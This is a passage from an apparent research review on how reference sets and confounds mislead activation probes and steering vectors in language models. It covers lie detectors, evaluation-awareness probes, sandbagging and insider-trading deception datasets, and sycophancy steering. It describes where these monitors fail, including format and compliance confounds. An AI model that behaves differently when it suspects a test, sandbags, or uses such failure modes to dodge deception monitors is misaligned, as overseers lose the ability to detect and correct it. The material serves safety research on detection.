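A dataset effect would produce this order. All of these directions concern safety, and they look most like CoCoNot's other kinds when they come from CoCoNot and least like them when the source cancels out. The pattern isn't proof, because the content of the safety requests also differs between collections. The source also isn't the main influence, because CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to SorryBench's four directions (0.85 on average) than to CoCoNot's non-safety kinds. Still, a shared reference set makes the 11 directions comparable only if the targets differ from it in the same incidental ways.

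### Honest and dishonest instructions

In lie detection, choosing a comparison often means choosing instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, trains probes on the same factual sentences after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest. Changing this pair of instructions changes both the target and the reference, but not the sentences.

The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four things, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each one explained. They then repeated this on Llama 3.3 70B:

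| What varied | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the range of options tested. The Gemma probes covered only three layers (20, 25 and 31), whereas the researchers wrote dozens of instruction pairs. Testing every layer would have given layer a larger share. Even so, changing the instructions made a large difference, while switching among 12 sets of sentences with quite different logical structures made almost none.

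The original pair, which earlier researchers had used, tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 34 rewordings of this contrast and 16 pairs for particular kinds of deception. The pair for concealment, for example, contrasts being transparent about the basis for a claim with leaving out relevant context. The researchers then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies:

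| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

A better universal probe therefore gained 0.032, and matching probes to datasets gained 0.108. The largest gain was on a dataset from the MASK benchmark, whose prompts pressure the model to lie about something it knows. The original probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, while a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, but it answers a question about software faults truthfully. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe for outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may react when the model departs from what its role requires, even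 by telling the truth.

From this they argue against looking for a universal lie detector. They think the instructions determine which kind of deceptive intent a probe detects, and that lying under pressure, hiding an ability and inventing a source differ enough to need different probes. An organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it most, write instructions for that kind, and test the probe on matching scenarios. It could also run several probes together.

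The 0.108 overestimates what this would achieve, because picking the best of 16 probes on the test data partly rewards luck, and one dataset has only 54 replies. The researchers checked this by choosing a probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage is real. Choosing a probe this way still required labelled lies from the setting of interest.

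They also wrote new test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds of deception, with wording unlike the training instructions. This guards against a probe succeeding only because its instructions resemble the test prompts. That is a serious worry, because prompts strongly affected the detectors in von Klinski and colleagues' stress tests. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the original probe for 12. This is decent support for matching, but weaker than the paper's title implies. Many probes did well on the same scenarios, and the scores of six, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, correlated with each other at 0.84–0.97. The 16 probes fell into four groups, so an organisation might need only a few detectors rather than one for each kind of deception.

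The direction can also change when the labels are defined in the same way. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) computes two directions by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, using 80 pairs of questions for each. One direction uses questions where the labels agree with the model's own probabilities, and the other uses questions where they conflict. The two directions point opposite ways along the axes that the paper examines, so at least one of them must largely reflect which answer the model gives a higher probability.

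### Baseline words in introspection experiments

The reference set may also affect whether a model reports a thought injected into its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey adds a concept vector to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Sometimes the model says yes and names the concept. To get the vector for "bread", Lindsey takes the activation just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for 100 baseline words, which are the same for every concept. Repeating the experiment with a different 100 words would test whether the model's reports depend on the choice of baseline.

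Replacing one baseline set with another adds the same vector to every concept vector, namely the old baseline average minus the new one. If both sets are random samples of words, this vector is small. Suppose that activations for different words scatter independently around a common average, and that "bread" is about as far from that average as a typical word. Two versions of the "bread" vector, each with its own 100 random baseline words, would then have a cosine of about 0.99. With five baseline words each, the cosine would be about 0.83. But if one set contains household objects and the other contains abstract ideas, larger samples won't remove the difference, because the two kinds of words have different average activations.

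A shift that is the same for every concept carries no information about which concept the researcher injected, so it should not by itself help the model name "bread". But it could affect whether the model notices an injection at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses Lindsey's recipe for 500 concepts and finds that the model reported an injection in at least 32% of trials for 242 of them. A linear regression on the concept vectors explains 44.4% of the variation in these rates. If detection depends partly on a linear property of the vector, adding the same vector to all 500 would raise or lower that property, and some concepts could cross the 32% threshold.

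Whether this happens is an open question. A simple test would be to compute the vectors again with several different baseline sets, inject them at the same strength, and compare how often the model notices and names the concept. One attempt failed at the first step because the small model it used, Qwen3 4B, did not show the original effect. The usual control, a trial with no injection, measures how often the model falsely claims to notice something. It can't answer the question because it doesn't involve the baseline words.

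### Multi-contrast triangulation

One response to this problem is to use several references and check whether they agree. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) calls this multi-contrast triangulation. The method compares the target with several references that all lack the property of interest but differ from one another in other ways. It then averages the differences between the target and each reference, which should partly cancel whatever varies among the references.

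Tuomi writes that what a contrast brings out is "chosen, not discovered", and uses the phrase "hot dog" as the main example. The method subtracts one prompt's activation from another's and lists the words that the difference points toward. In the small model Phi-2, subtracting "The cold dog was" from "The hot dog was" gives food words from layer 8 onward. Subtracting the average of 100 ordinary sentences from a sentence about a hot dog does not give clear food words until around layers 24 to 28. At layer 20, changing the reference from "The cold dog was" to "the cold dog was", with the target unchanged, moved the best food word from rank 3 to rank 12, counting from 0. It also lowered the cosine with a cleaner version of the direction from 0.85 to 0.64.

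Tuomi made five contrasts by subtracting activations for cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs from those for a hot dog. The contrasts had cosines of 0.72–0.84 with each other. If each is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, a typical cosine of 0.78 means that a single contrast has a cosine of 0.88 with the shared part, and the average of all five has a cosine of 0.97 with it. Using five contrasts also helped in two other small models, where a single contrast gave no clear food words at the word "dog". The best food word rose from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia 1.4B and from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

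Averaging the five differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average of the five baselines, so averaging over Lindsey's 100 words is already a kind of triangulation. Tuomi adds a reason for choosing each baseline and keeps the contrasts separate, so that their cosines show how much the choice matters. An auditor could do the same for lying by computing one direction against honest role-play, another against honest mistakes and a third against plain factual answers, then comparing the three before averaging them.

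Agreement among the contrasts is reassuring only if the baselines differ enough. All five of Tuomi's were live dogs, so none of them could cancel the difference between an animal and an object, which matters in Phi-2. Tuomi moved the activation for "cold dog" toward "hot dog" along separate directions for being edible and for being a pet, then measured what share of the food and animal predictions were about food. Changing edibility alone raised the share from 0% to 3%, changing petness alone raised it to 1%, and changing both raised it to 98%. The triangulated "food" direction therefore probably mixes edibility and petness.

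A temperature difference also remains, because the target is "hot" in all five comparisons. If hot counts as 1, cold as −1 and the other adjectives as 0, the difference falls only from 2 with the single contrast to 1.2 with the average. Adding "hot brick" to the baselines would reduce both problems, since a brick can be hot but is neither food nor a pet.

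## Experiments that separate the behaviour from its confounds

Swapping reference sets shows how much a direction depends on them, but not which property the direction responds to. A crossed design, called a factorial design in brain imaging, can separate the behaviour from one suspected confound at a time by showing how a detector scores each combination of the two.

### How a crossed design works

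Several of these experiments concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. Auditors care about it because a model that behaved well only during tests would look safer than it is. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, researchers usually compare benchmark questions with messages from real users. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so in these data every test also looks like a test. Two further kinds of text separate the two properties:

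| Text | Detector for tests | Detector for benchmark format |
|---|---|---|
| Test question in benchmark format | Flags it | Flags it |
| Test question in casual format | Flags it | Ignores it |
| User request in benchmark format | Ignores it | Flags it |
| User request in casual format | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The usual comparison uses only the first and last rows. In the additive model it gives the direction b + c, where b is the vector for tests and c is the vector for benchmark format. Along that direction, the average scores of the two middle rows differ by

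(b − c) · (b + c) = (length of b)² − (length of c)²

If c is longer than b, the detector ranks the middle rows backwards, however well it did on its training data. Its direction may still contain a good deal of the behaviour. For example, if b and c are perpendicular and c is 1.5 times as long as b, the direction has a cosine of 0.55 with b. A score below chance on the middle rows therefore means that the confound outweighs the behaviour in this direction, but the model's activations may still contain all the information an auditor needs.

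The four rows can also serve as training data, because the main effect computed from all four does not contain c.

### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran this experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with texts from the following sources:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
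| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT |

To fill the top right cell, Devbunova sorted the user messages by the benchmark they could fit and kept only those that fitted one. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them, for example as a question with four answer options, without marking the right answer or mentioning a test.

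Length was an obvious shortcut for a probe, because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user message had 113. Devbunova therefore sampled user messages to match the benchmark questions' length distribution, which left 1,076 of each. This matched only the two cells that the standard probe learns from; the rewritten messages were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

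The probes were logistic regressions on the activation at the last token. The standard one learned from benchmark questions and user messages alone, and the other learned from all four cells. At layer 24, they classified these shares of each cell as evaluations:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
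| Trained on all four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe acted as a format detector in every cell, at every reported layer from 8 to 31. Training on all four cells cut the false alarm rate on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%.

Neither formal language nor stray answers explain the false alarms. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in an academic tone but left out the benchmark layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. When some early rewrites still included an answer to the question, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94–95%.

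In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in format between the three kinds of task explained all of that accuracy.

### Where the texts came from

The improved probe may also have a confound. All of the deployment texts come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation texts do, so a probe that detected ShareGPT's typical subjects would get the same scores as one that detected tests. The held-out texts are a fifth of the same pool, so scores on them can't distinguish the two. Unless the split kept each user message with its rewritten version, the message could be in the training set and the rewritten version in the test set.

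The MuTual cell is the most suspicious. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue, leaving out the task, and describes the result as an approximation. These lines are everyday talk with little that could indicate a test, yet the probe classified every one as an evaluation.

The probe also classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment. These prompts are harmful requests written for safety testing, so they are evaluations in a casual format, from sources outside the probe's training data. A probe that detects provenance would not be expected to flag them. However, the model may not recognise them as tests either. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5 27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation. With a system prompt saying that it belonged to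 a family of models that does this, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to MMLU but only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench. It also marked 14.8% of its answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' messages. The source of a text is therefore a poor label for whether a model recognises it as an evaluation, and the probe could be partly right to flag none of the safety prompts.

The probes can also be compared with the models' own answers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify the 5,733 prompts in Devbunova's dataset as evaluation or deployment. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Both models relied on format, as the standard probe did. So the improved probe detected either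 information that Llama did not use in its answers or something other than context.

Nayan and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. They trained probes on another dataset, drawn from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), and tested them on rewritten prompts. The rewriting lowered Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 0.575 to 0.338, while the probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the internal signal does not depend on format. But in this dataset the evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real requests. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change which collection it came from, so differences in content could still account for much of the score. A more convincing test would hold out whole sources, training on some benchmarks and chat collections and testing on others, with all four cells in both the training and test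 sets.

### Sixteen matched pairs

Matched pairs keep differences between prompt sources out of the training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The two prompts in a pair set the same task, but one says "You are talking to a real user" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The direction is the average difference between their activations at the last token. The researchers tested whether this direction could distinguish 100 prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark from 100 WildChat messages. They repeated the test with ten samples of prompts in each of six models, and in every model the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

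The separation between MASK and WildChat is decent evidence that something carries over from the training pairs to real datasets, because none of the test prompts resembles those pairs. But the two test sets differ in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the direction is unlikely to consist mainly of surface features, since each pair holds style and content fixed. This supports how they built the direction more than how they tested it. Even a clean direction for "evaluator" could separate the two datasets because MASK prompts involve roles and instructions, which may shift activations along that direction for reasons unrelated to evaluators.

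A direction for evaluation should point the same way on every benchmark, but in some results it does not. In the middle layers of Nemotron 49B, with scores averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, the orientation that worked for GSM8K and TruthfulQA was backwards for MASK, where the score was about 0.3. In the two Olmo models, the score fell below chance at several layers.

Matching also does not determine which words should represent "evaluation". Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce deployment, then wrapped all 36 combinations around identical task texts. In ten models, two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions from different wordings. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, while 40%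 was specific to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording.

The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Published studies disagree about whether larger models show a stronger evaluation signal, and Noël got both results with four sizes of Qwen2.5. When Noël kept the evaluation wording fixed and changed only the deployment wording, the correlation between model size and detection score moved from 0.94 to −0.82. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given wording was similar in separate halves of the test items, so noise does not explain most of the disagreement. Noël recommends adding more wordings to such studies, because more test items barely improve the reliability of the comparison between models.

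Donnelly and colleagues also tested the direction from the 16 pairs by checking whether it could predict the § symbol. This test uses the model's own response to each prompt as the label, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a difference between datasets. They tried ten linear probes, including this one, and none predicted the symbol reliably. Some of the failure may come from changes during retraining, because they computed the probes in the original Qwen model and applied them to the retrained one. But the task was fairly easy, because the retrained model mostly relied on conspicuous cues, such as the look of a test question.

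### Truth and the answer a prompt calls for

A researcher can eliminate differences in source by generating all the cells from one template. *The Truth Was Never Gone* does this with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so the letter alone carries no information.

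The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so an ally-trained probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1 on rival trials. In the paper, Gemma 2 9B was trained with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the test. A probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 for truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

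Validation on held-out ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified those trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Training on allies does not always fail. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. When the training data are uncrossed, the result depends on other details of the model and the fit.

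The second probe's score of 1.000 also has caveats. The probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which an auditor may not have. Since the system prompt states the bit, the probe may also be detecting a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both roles in that version stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely. But the model lied to rivals on only some of those trials.

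Offering more than two answer options can also separate the truth from the model's reply. With two options, a probe can find the correct answer by detecting which one the model falsely gives and picking the other. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that scored 0.985 on such a task but fell to chance when trained on honest trials and tested on concealing ones. With several options in varied positions, the lie no longer reveals the correct answer. A method that compared the options for each question still worked when trained and tested in the same way.

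### Lie detectors in role-play

The largest test of this kind for lie detectors comes from von Klinski and colleagues. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts. Five come from the real world (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a loyal Party member from *1984*) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). Each persona answered 77–135 yes/no questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. A language model and then one of the researchers checked the answers, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses.

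In the original data, the prompt alone reveals which answer is true, so the researchers also tested the probes with both answers after the persona prompt. In this shared-persona condition, the true answer is less likely, and giving it means disobeying the prompt. In an appendix, they complete the crossed design by placing both answers after the assistant prompt, where the true answer fits the prompt. A probe that detects truth should do well in both conditions, while one that detects obedience should do well only after the assistant prompt.

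The researchers also built three datasets that set truth against one suspected confound at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly every recorded answer is wrong. By the next question, it gives the wrong answer a probability of about 99.9%.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
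- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other examples swap the brackets.

They tested eight earlier probes, along with a chat version of one of them and a new probe of their own. The table shows AUROCs on Llama, with each probe listed by its training data:

| Training data | Original prompts | Both after assistant prompt | Both after persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
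|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, bare text | 0.628 | 0.766 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts, chat replies | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, using PCA | 0.921 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
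| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.881 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.090 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

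Most of the earlier probes look usable on the original prompts. Three of them score 0.819–0.991 when both answers follow the assistant prompt, but fall below chance when both follow the persona prompt. Inserting answers the model would not have given does not explain this drop, because half of the answers after the assistant prompt were also inserted.

Compliance was the hardest test. Every earlier probe except one scored between 0.032 and 0.393, so they ranked obedient false answers as more truthful than disobedient true ones. The exception scored 0.956, but this is weak evidence that it tracks truth. The compliance set contains only obedient false answers and disobedient true ones, so a probe that tracks disobedience would score just as well. This probe also got truth almost entirely backwards on two of the other tests. A fully crossed design, with obedient true answers and disobedient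 false ones as well, would have shown which it was tracking.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how leaving one combination of behaviour and reply out of a probe's training data can matter. The model answered honestly, lied and then confessed, or lied and then denied it. The probe reads the model's activation as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. Some liars say "no", so the reply alone does not determine the label. But the researchers discarded cases where an honest model said it had lied, so in the training data a "yes" always follows a lie.

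Results on the Gemma models show how hard it is to predict which confound will make a probe fail. The chat version of the facts probe, trained on the same data for each model, scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests and 1.000 on the original prompts, but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. As von Klinski and colleagues conclude, there are probably other confounds that nobody has identified.

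### Training data that break the link

The new probe was trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training data were plain statements and a third were negated ones, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", all following a request to state a fact. The last third were questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In one example, the system prompt is an instruction to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest.

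These questions supply the combinations of truth and obedience that the earlier data lacked. A true statement complies with a request to state a fact but violates an instruction to answer wrongly, and the reverse holds for a false statement. Truth and obedience still go together in two-thirds of the examples, so the design isn't balanced, but no probe can fit all of the examples by tracking obedience alone.

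An ablation, in which the researchers added one change at a time to the original facts probe, shows what helped in Llama:

| Version | Original prompts | Both after persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at their last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn token instead | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
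| Wrong-answer instructions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The first gain on persona answers came entirely from the choice of token, and the chat format added nothing. Only the last step fixed the compliance test. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to a related problem. It balances four classes of answer so that features of the answer alone can't predict whether it is correct.

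The perfect scores on the three confound tests are weaker evidence than they look, since the researchers designed the training data with likelihood and compliance in mind. The persona answers are a better test because they look nothing like facts about cities. On these, the new probe averaged at least 0.900 in all three models, in both the original and shared-persona conditions. In Gemma 3, though, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt beat it in the shared-persona condition, 0.934 to 0.900. The new probe also did worse on fictional characters, scoring only 0.693 in Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models were trained on so much text about such worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

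### What counts as a lie

These scores depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues judge every answer against what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it is playing a character. They do this because a user who reads that bleeding cures a fever gets the same bad information whether or not the model was acting.

Others would reject this definition. On the standard definition, which depends on what the speaker believes, an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. It is also unclear whether the relevant belief is the model's or the character's. The researchers themselves say that such answers are "not clear examples of deception". If the character's beliefs are the relevant ones, a low score after the persona prompt could count as a success, because the probe is tracking those beliefs.

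This objection doesn't apply to the compliance test, because no character is involved and "[11]" is a false answer to 7 + 6 on any definition. The right definition for an auditor depends on the detector's purpose. A detector meant to stop false medical advice should flag the medieval physician, while one meant to catch a model deceiving its developers probably shouldn't.

### What a role-play probe leaves out

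A probe can also fail on a new kind of deception because it learned the wrong information from the activations. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be near perfect on data like its training set and below chance on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether the activations contain the information that such probes miss.

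Researchers trained a probe in Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenes that offer a reason to lie, with 172 deceptive and 59 honest replies. They then tested it on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model plays a trader who has used insider information. It either writes a report that may leave this out, or has already hidden it and must answer a direct question about it. In the third, the prompt tells the model to do badly on purpose at some tasks (sandbagging).

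The role-play probe did fairly well on the direct question, with an AUROC of 0.874, but poorly on the other two. To see whether the information was missing, the researchers trained new probes on each target dataset using only the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. The new probes scored much higher on held-out examples, reaching 0.950 on the direct question.

The researchers then looked for a better probe that still learned its weights from role-play. They added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the target data, and stopped after 8–15 components on average. This search requires labelled lies of the target kind, so they also tried a method that doesn't. GPT-5 mini read the role-play texts at both extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to indicate deception elsewhere. They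 ran this twice and kept the 19 components that got its highest rating both times.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by GPT-5 mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

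The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. GPT-5 mini described several of them as differences in wording, such as an explicit "No" rather than an admission. Those differences help detect deception in scenes where liars mostly deny things, but a trader can also deceive by leaving something out of a report. The components that GPT-5 mini rated highly included a broader contrast between deflecting a question and giving details.

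Yoo and Skapars conclude that the problem is mainly choosing the right subspace, meaning the right set of components. Their results support this for the insider trading report, where the method without target labels closed 78% of the gap to the search that used them. For sandbagging, it closed only 25%.

It is less clear that the search found a general signal of deception. When it used all of the target data, it chose 13 components for the report and 15 for sandbagging, with only three in common. It chose seven for the direct question, none of which it had chosen for the report, although both concern the same insider trading. Each target dataset also has its own confounds, and a search that uses the dataset's labels can select components that track those confounds. Adding honest denials and lies that deny nothing to the role-play scenes would separate deception from denial and test the explanation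 more directly.

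## Comparisons with random and relabelled directions

Researchers who steer a model often claim that its behaviour changed because the steering direction represents a particular concept, such as honesty. To support this claim, they compare the direction with others that should not represent the concept. These comparison directions serve as a reference set, and a badly chosen one can mislead in the same way as a badly chosen reference dataset.

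### What a random vector rules out

A steering vector is usually compared with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does not change the behaviour, the steering effect is not simply the result of disturbing the activations by that amount. *Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, is a typical case. Random planes had little or no effect in five of six models, which the paper takes as evidence that meaningful directions matter.

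Outperforming random vectors is an easy test for a steering vector to pass. In a space of d dimensions, a random vector's cosine with any fixed direction averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For activations with 4,000 dimensions that is 0.016, so about 95% of random vectors have cosines between −0.03 and 0.03. Random vectors therefore contain almost none of the behaviour or of any confound. If a steering vector is the sum of a behaviour component b and a confound c, and c produces the whole effect, the vector will outperform random vectors as easily as if b had produced it.

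A vector can have a large effect on behaviour without matching the target concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and found that the vectors almost never pointed toward the sparse autoencoder latents for those concepts. The vectors with the largest effects, which came from gradient-based training, were nearly perpendicular to the relevant latents. Latents are an imperfect standard, though, since a model may represent a concept in some other way.

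Random vectors sometimes steer models too. In *CogBias* (2026), steering reduced cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, by 26–30% in two large models. Random and perpendicular vectors also reduced them, and the learned vectors did only 1.6% better. Vectors learned for one family of biases worked about as well on other families. The paper infers that its vectors capture something common to many biases. A simpler explanation is that many disturbances of this size lower the bias score, perhaps by disrupting the answers. In Qwen2.5 72B, the settings that worked best against biases of judgement also lowered scores on other benchmarks by 19 percentage points.

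How random directions compare with learned ones also depends on how researchers set the steering strength. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, but when the strength varied with the context, they did about as well as learned ones on several tasks. The varying strength may supply information that a random direction lacks.

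### Matching vectors by their side effects

Steering vectors of equal length can differ in strength relative to the activations they are added to, and comparisons that ignore this can badly mislead. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The raw steering vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation it was added to, with no clear relation to model size. Under a standard procedure, larger models seemed easier to steer. This trend disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of three things: the units of strength, the score, or the use of a fixed layer and strength.

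They expressed strength as a share of the activation's length, which makes models easier to compare. But two vectors of the same length in the same model can still disturb its output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts, much as Sadeghi and Becker did when they compared probes with differences of means. They measure this effect with the KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before steering (p) with those after it (q):

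KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The KL divergence is 0 if steering changes nothing. If steering shifts the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%, it is about 0.10. For every vector, Luo and colleagues searched for a strength that produced a KL of 0.09–0.11 on a set of neutral prompts, looking 16 tokens ahead. The search never used the behaviour scores, so nobody could tune a vector's strength to improve its score.

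The neutral prompts are also a reference set, and changing them can change the result. For small pushes, KL grows with the square of the strength, so if a vector produces four times the KL on a second set of prompts, matching halves its strength. If the neutral prompts include many questions on which the model tends to flatter the user, a vector against flattery would change those answers a great deal, and matching would weaken it relative to random vectors. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the match holds only for a given set of prompts, number of tokens and model setting.

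### Three comparison families

The main test in *SteerCheck* concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. Luo and colleagues computed an ordinary difference of means from contrast pairs at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. On 128 test items, steering raised the raw score of the non-sycophantic answer relative to the sycophantic one by an average of 4.23.

They compared this with 960 other vectors at the same KL, 320 of each kind:

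- **Random:** vectors pointing in any direction.
- **Main components:** random mixtures of the eight leading principal components of the activations. These test whether any push along the main axes of variation would do.
- **Flipped labels:** the same contrast pairs, but with a coin toss for each pair to decide which text counts as the target. These keep the texts and the calculation but are meant to break the link to sycophancy.

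| Comparison | Effect at the 95th percentile | Vectors that beat 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Main components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Flipped labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The researchers had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the anti-sycophancy vector passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third. That failure is hard to interpret because a quarter of the flipped-label vectors still pointed in much the same direction as the anti-sycophancy vector, as the cosines in the last column show.

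### Why flipping labels can preserve the direction

Two contrast pairs with differences (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an average difference of (1, 0). Tossing a coin to decide whether to swap each pair's labels gives four equally likely directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The first is the original direction and the last is its opposite.

If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, each flipped-label vector would be a multiple of the original. The flipped and unflipped pairs would mostly cancel, so the multiple would usually be small, but matching the KL would scale the vector back to full strength. About half of the flipped-label vectors would then steer exactly as well as the original, so a perfect steering vector would fail the test.

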